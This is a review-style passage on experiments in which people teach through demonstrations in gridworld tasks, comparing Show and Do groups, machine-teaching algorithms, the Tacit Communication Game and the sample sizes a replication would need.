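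These experiments extend only the observer's side of the theory to very young children and real objects, because the adults demonstrating were following a script. Ho and colleagues built their models after the results were known, although they report that the patterns hold across a range of settings.

### Safe colours are easier to teach than dangerous ones

How much a teacher can add depends on which colours are safe. On the eight-square board from the introduction, the straight path takes three moves. Suppose a teacher is willing to use five. The literal observer makes the same assumptions about a doer as before, and starts by giving each of the four possibilities a probability of 25%.

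| Truth | Belief in the truth after the straight path | After the best five-move path | What the five-move path does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 22% | 69% | Crosses orange and purple |
| Only orange safe | 25% | 55% | Steps onto orange and back down |
| Only purple safe | 25% | 47% | Steps onto purple and back down |
| Both dangerous | 28% | 35% | Goes up from START and back down |

In the last row, the teacher first moves to the white square above START, which is next to orange. From there, crossing orange would be as quick as going back down, so turning back suggests that orange is dangerous. But this path gives very little information about purple.

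With a teaching weight of 10, the two extra moves are worth about 4.7 points to the teacher when both colours are safe and 0.7 when both are dangerous. A teacher who is even slightly impatient would therefore walk straight to the goal when both colours are dangerous, as a doer would.

The real paths show a similar unevenness. In 2016, Ho and colleagues fitted the points-only model separately for each group and reward function, choosing the temperature λ that gave the highest median likelihood. A higher λ means a typical path was less efficient.

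| Safe colours | λ, Do group | λ, Show group |
|---|---|---|
| Orange, purple and cyan | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Orange and purple | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Orange and cyan | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Purple and cyan | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Orange only | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Purple only | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Cyan only | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When every colour was dangerous, the two groups had the same λ, as one would expect. When every colour was safe, the Show group's λ was four times as high. The number of safe colours can't fully explain this, since the groups also had the same λ when orange and cyan were safe, but different ones when only purple was safe. The layout probably matters too, because a teacher doesn't need a detour to show the safe colours if an efficient route already crosses them.

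These fits describe a typical participant, so they can miss a minority who taught in the other rounds. The 2018 likelihood-ratio tests used everyone's paths and rejected the points-only model for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show group. Four of the eight have at most one safe colour, so the tests rejected the model for at least three of those four. If the tests are sound (their threshold may have been too low), some people were teaching even when they had at most one safe colour to show.

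The same 2016 fits give a reason to be cautious about the trajectory model. Its α is meant to measure how hard the teacher tries, but it ranged from 1 to 20 across the Show group's reward functions. The same 29 people played all of those rounds, and they are unlikely to have tried 20 times as hard when only orange and cyan were safe as when every color was safe.

Human observers were also much better at some reward functions than others. In the 2018 analysis, accuracy varied between reward functions with a standard deviation of 0.92 in log-odds, nearly three times the variation between demonstrators. If observers are right 75% of the time on a typical reward function, they would be right about 88% of the time on one a standard deviation easier and 55% on one a standard deviation harder. Replacing a Do demonstration with a Show demonstration would raise accuracy from 75% to 82%.

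An average over all eight reward functions therefore mixes rounds where a teacher can do a lot with rounds where they can do very little. If the whole difference of 0.11 in colour entropy came from the four reward functions with at least two safe colours, the difference would be 0.22 in those rounds and zero in the rest. A study that mostly used boards with fewer than two safe colours could find almost no difference between showing and doing, even with the same people.

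The goal task has a smaller version of this problem, since only two of its three goals allow a clearer route. The difference between the groups didn't detectably depend on which of those two goals was used (F(1,57) = 0.98, p = .32).

A teacher who could talk would convey danger as easily as safety. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compares language with demonstration in a cooperative teaching game. Language lost more effectiveness than demonstration when the teacher and learner perceived the situation differently, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

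### How unevenly people teach

Individual fits suggested that some Show participants taught much more consistently than others. The observers' answers better indicate how much this mattered, because they measure what each demonstrator conveyed.

The Show effect was 0.40 in log-odds, and the standard deviation between demonstrators was 0.33. If demonstrators in both groups varied by this amount and their scores roughly followed a bell curve, about 11% of the Show group would have taught observers less than the average Do participant, who was not trying to teach. A randomly chosen Show participant would teach observers more than a randomly chosen Do participant about 80% of the time.

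The instruction to show helps most people, but some still don't teach well. An experimenter also can't reliably tell from the paths who received it. If the groups are the same size, Milli and Dragan's individual fits imply that a person whose paths look like teaching has an 87% chance of being from the Show group, and one whose paths look like doing has a 75% chance of being from the Do group.

People may have varied less in the jumper task than in the coloured-tile task. The Show group's average teaching weights were similar in both, but the standard errors in the 2021 paper imply a standard deviation of about 5.0 for the jumper task and 7.3 for coloured tiles. One possible reason is that steps in the jumper task lose points, which discourages the longest demonstrations. Ho and colleagues plot the coloured-tile paths for each reward function and attribute their wide range to the task being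 open-ended.

Nobody has tested whether the same people would teach well on another day or in another task. As a first check, researchers could use the existing data, splitting each person's eight coloured-tile rounds in half, with similar numbers of safe colours in each half, and seeing whether those who taught well in one half also did so in the other. If they didn't, much of the variation between people would reflect momentary attention or luck.

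### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, had already asked how close people come to the best possible lesson. Their participants chose only where a demonstration began. When someone clicked on a square, the program drew an optimal path from there to the goal, so nobody could take a detour or make a wrong move. In the coloured-tile task, by contrast, the start is fixed and participants choose the path.

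The two choices can serve a similar purpose. On the eight-square board, a teacher who could start from the white square above START wouldn't need a detour to show that both colours are safe. From there, the route over orange and purple takes four moves, which is as short as any other route, and it raises a literal observer's belief that both colours are safe from 25% to 64%.

Cakmak and Lopes assume that the learner knows which features matter, such as types of terrain, but not how many points each is worth. The learner can infer from each move in an optimal demonstration that no other move from that square would have been better, which rules out some combinations of values. Their algorithm measures uncertainty by drawing many random combinations and calculating the share that still fit. It then adds whichever demonstration reduces that share most, and repeats.

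This method doesn't look ahead, but if the teacher always follows the same path from a given square, the method rules out at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many combinations as the best possible set of the same size.

A starting square is most informative when the alternatives to the best route are almost as good. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of battery on each light square and 10 on each dark one, and the learner doesn't know the figure for dark squares. From one square, the robot can cross 4 dark squares or go around over 12 light ones. If it goes around, the learner can conclude only that a dark square uses at least 3 units. From a square further back, the choice is between 4 dark squares and 38 light ones. Going around still saves 2 units, and now the learner can conclude that a dark square uses at least 9.5.

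Cakmak and Lopes compared the algorithm's demonstrations with optimal paths from randomly chosen squares on four navigation tasks. In the first two, the robot had to reach a single target over two kinds of terrain. In the other two, it could go to either of two targets. To perform similarly well, the learner needed about 16 times as many random demonstrations in the first two tasks and about 8 times as many in the last two.

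The researchers then recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, ten for each combination of task and instructions. Participants were told they were preparing a robot for a mission on a foreign planet. The unguided group read only that they should choose the most informative paths. The guided group also read that the robot should see every type of terrain, and that a path teaches more if other paths from around the same place are good options too. Each person earned $0.25, and whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples received a $4 award.

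| What the robot had to learn | Uncertainty, algorithm | Unguided people | Guided people | Optimal lessons, unguided | Optimal lessons, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains use the same energy | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| One terrain uses ten times as much | 0.0006 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Both targets hold equal treasure | 0.035 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
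| One target holds twice as much | 0.027 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Without advice, 5 of 40 people gave an optimal lesson, compared with 17 of 40 who were given a few sentences of it. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 48. The advice narrowed the gap between people and the algorithm by 17% in the first task, 44% in the second, 62% in the third and 41% in the fourth.

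Each task on its own has too little data to conclude much. Only the second shows a statistically significant fall in uncertainty. The paper's text names the third as the significant one, but the p-value given for that task is .07. The count of optimal lessons pooled across tasks is better evidence that the advice worked.

The mistakes were sensible. Some people assumed that the longest path would teach the most, while others started very close to the goal, tried to include obstacles or gave too few demonstrations. Some choices were nearly optimal. In the second task, for example, three guided participants started in a corner from which the path still passed the important junction.

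Since everyone in this experiment was teaching, it can't replicate the difference between showing and doing. The Show group's paths taught more than the Do group's, but that comparison doesn't measure how much better the lessons could have been. Cakmak and Lopes did measure this, and found a lot of room for improvement. They didn't compare people's choices with random ones, so we don't know whether unguided teachers did any better than chance.

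### How many demonstrations are enough

The algorithm may also set the wrong upper limit. Brown and Niekum (2019) argue in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it often underestimates how many demonstrations a learner needs.

One cause is how the algorithm handles ties. Suppose a teacher demonstrates two equally good moves from the same square, one onto orange and the other onto purple. The learner concludes that each colour is at least as good as the other, so the two must be equal. Hardly any randomly drawn combination of values satisfies an exact equality, so the measured uncertainty drops to zero and the algorithm stops. But the learner may still not know whether both colours are worth 0 or both are worth minus 2.

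Cakmak and Lopes report four uncertainties for their algorithm, and none is zero, so this error doesn't seem to have affected their ceiling. A more general problem is the stopping rule. The algorithm stops when uncertainty falls below a threshold that the user chooses, and this threshold has no fixed connection to how well the learner will perform.

Brown and Niekum define success by performance. They look for the smallest set of demonstrations after which the learner, acting on the rewards it has inferred, earns within a chosen margin of what the teacher would. The learner doesn't have to recover the exact rewards, and couldn't, because many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which path is best.

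To find the set, they list the comparisons between moves that together determine the best behaviour, then choose demonstrations until every comparison is covered. If there are four comparisons, and one demonstration covers the first three while another covers the last two, those two are enough. This is a set cover problem. Finding the smallest possible set can take too long, but repeatedly choosing the demonstration that covers the most remaining comparisons gives a good approximation.

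This would be a better standard for a new study in which people choose starting squares. To score the coloured-tile teachers, it would have to include the new boards that the partner might face, because it measures the learner's performance only on the same board. It would also have to drop the assumption that every demonstrated move is optimal, which leaves out most of what the Show group did. Moving the marker back and forth between two safe colours isn't the quickest route, so an observer who treats each of those moves as optimal would draw the wrong conclusions.

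### Messages made only of moves

In Buidze and colleagues' Tacit Communication Game, a sender's path to one goal also has to reveal a receiver's hidden goal. *Recipient design in human communication* places the game in experimental semiotics, the study of how people invent ways of communicating. Removing words also removes their conventions and gives the experimenter more control over what the players have in common.

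In Buidze and colleagues' experiment, the most common message was to leave the route, touch the receiver's goal and carry on. This made up 64% of messages in the first sample and 55% in the second. Back-and-forth moves made up 21% and 27%, and simply passing through the receiver's goal made up 15% and 18%.

These are the same general kinds of path as the gridworld teachers took, but here each extra step lost both players a point. If the receiver's goal lies on a direct route of four steps, passing through leaves 6 points to win, while going back and forth once adds two steps and leaves 4. Given how often receivers understood each message, players would win about 2.5 points on average with either message in the first sample. In the second sample, they would win 1.7 by passing through and 3.0 by going back and forth. These figures are rough because senders used the two messages in different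 mixes of rounds, but they suggest that repetition was at least a reasonable choice.

The game differs from teaching a reward function in several ways:

| | Coloured-tile Show condition | Tacit Communication Game |
|---|---|---|
| What the path has to convey | Which colours are safe | Where a hidden goal is |
| Where the partner uses it | On a new board | On the same board |
| Price of an extra step | None | 1 point for each player |
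| Feedback on whether the partner understood | None | After each of 120 rounds |
| Comparison with people who aren't communicating | Yes | No |

The feedback matters most, because a sender who sees a message fail can try another, and over 120 rounds a pair can settle on a private code. The coloured-tile teachers had to guess how a stranger would interpret a single path, so their detours had to be understandable without practice.

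Buidze and colleagues also explain the moves differently. In their model, people expect a token to keep going straight, so a turn surprises them and a reversal surprises them most. The sender uses surprise to mark the receiver's goal, then takes the quickest route to their own. This requires much less reasoning about the partner than the belief-planning model does. The related study *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* tests this kind of explanation by having human receivers interpret paths from simulated senders.

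Surprise could explain some of the loops on coloured tiles, but not everything an observer learns from them. A sudden reversal next to a purple square draws attention to purple without indicating whether it is good or bad. To work that out, the observer has to consider what a player would gain or lose by stepping on it, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Players in the Tacit Communication Game only need to point to the right square, because they have nothing good or bad to convey.

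Children can play such games too. *Early Social Experience Predicts Referential Communicative Adjustments in Five-Year-Old Children* describes 24 five-year-olds who moved a bird around a nine-square board to show an adult's squirrel where an acorn was. The study links the children's early social experience to differences in how they adjusted their communication. The gridworld papers, by contrast, don't address why some adults taught more than others.

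### Replications

Two searches of a preprint archive found no direct replication or preregistered version of any of the three gridworld tasks. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because many psychology replications appear only in journals. For now, the evidence for a difference between the Do and Show groups comes from one research programme.

Other studies partly fill two of the gaps. The Tacit Communication Game penalizes detours. Cakmak and Lopes's participants believed they were teaching a robot, whereas the coloured-tile teachers thought they were helping another person. However, neither study included a Do group.

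A direct replication of the coloured-tile task would need relatively few participants if the true effect is *d* = 0.7. With 29 people per group, as in the original, it would have about a 75% chance of detecting the effect, and with 44 per group, a 90% chance. But small first studies often overestimate effects, and if the true effect is *d* = 0.4, a 90% chance would require about 130 people per group.

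The replication should use several layouts and register a separate prediction for each reward function on each layout. The belief-planning model predicts large differences between the groups when safe colours lie off the efficient route, and almost none when every colour is dangerous. If Show participants wandered just as much on the all-dangerous boards, that would count against the teaching explanation, even if the overall difference between the groups was as large as before.
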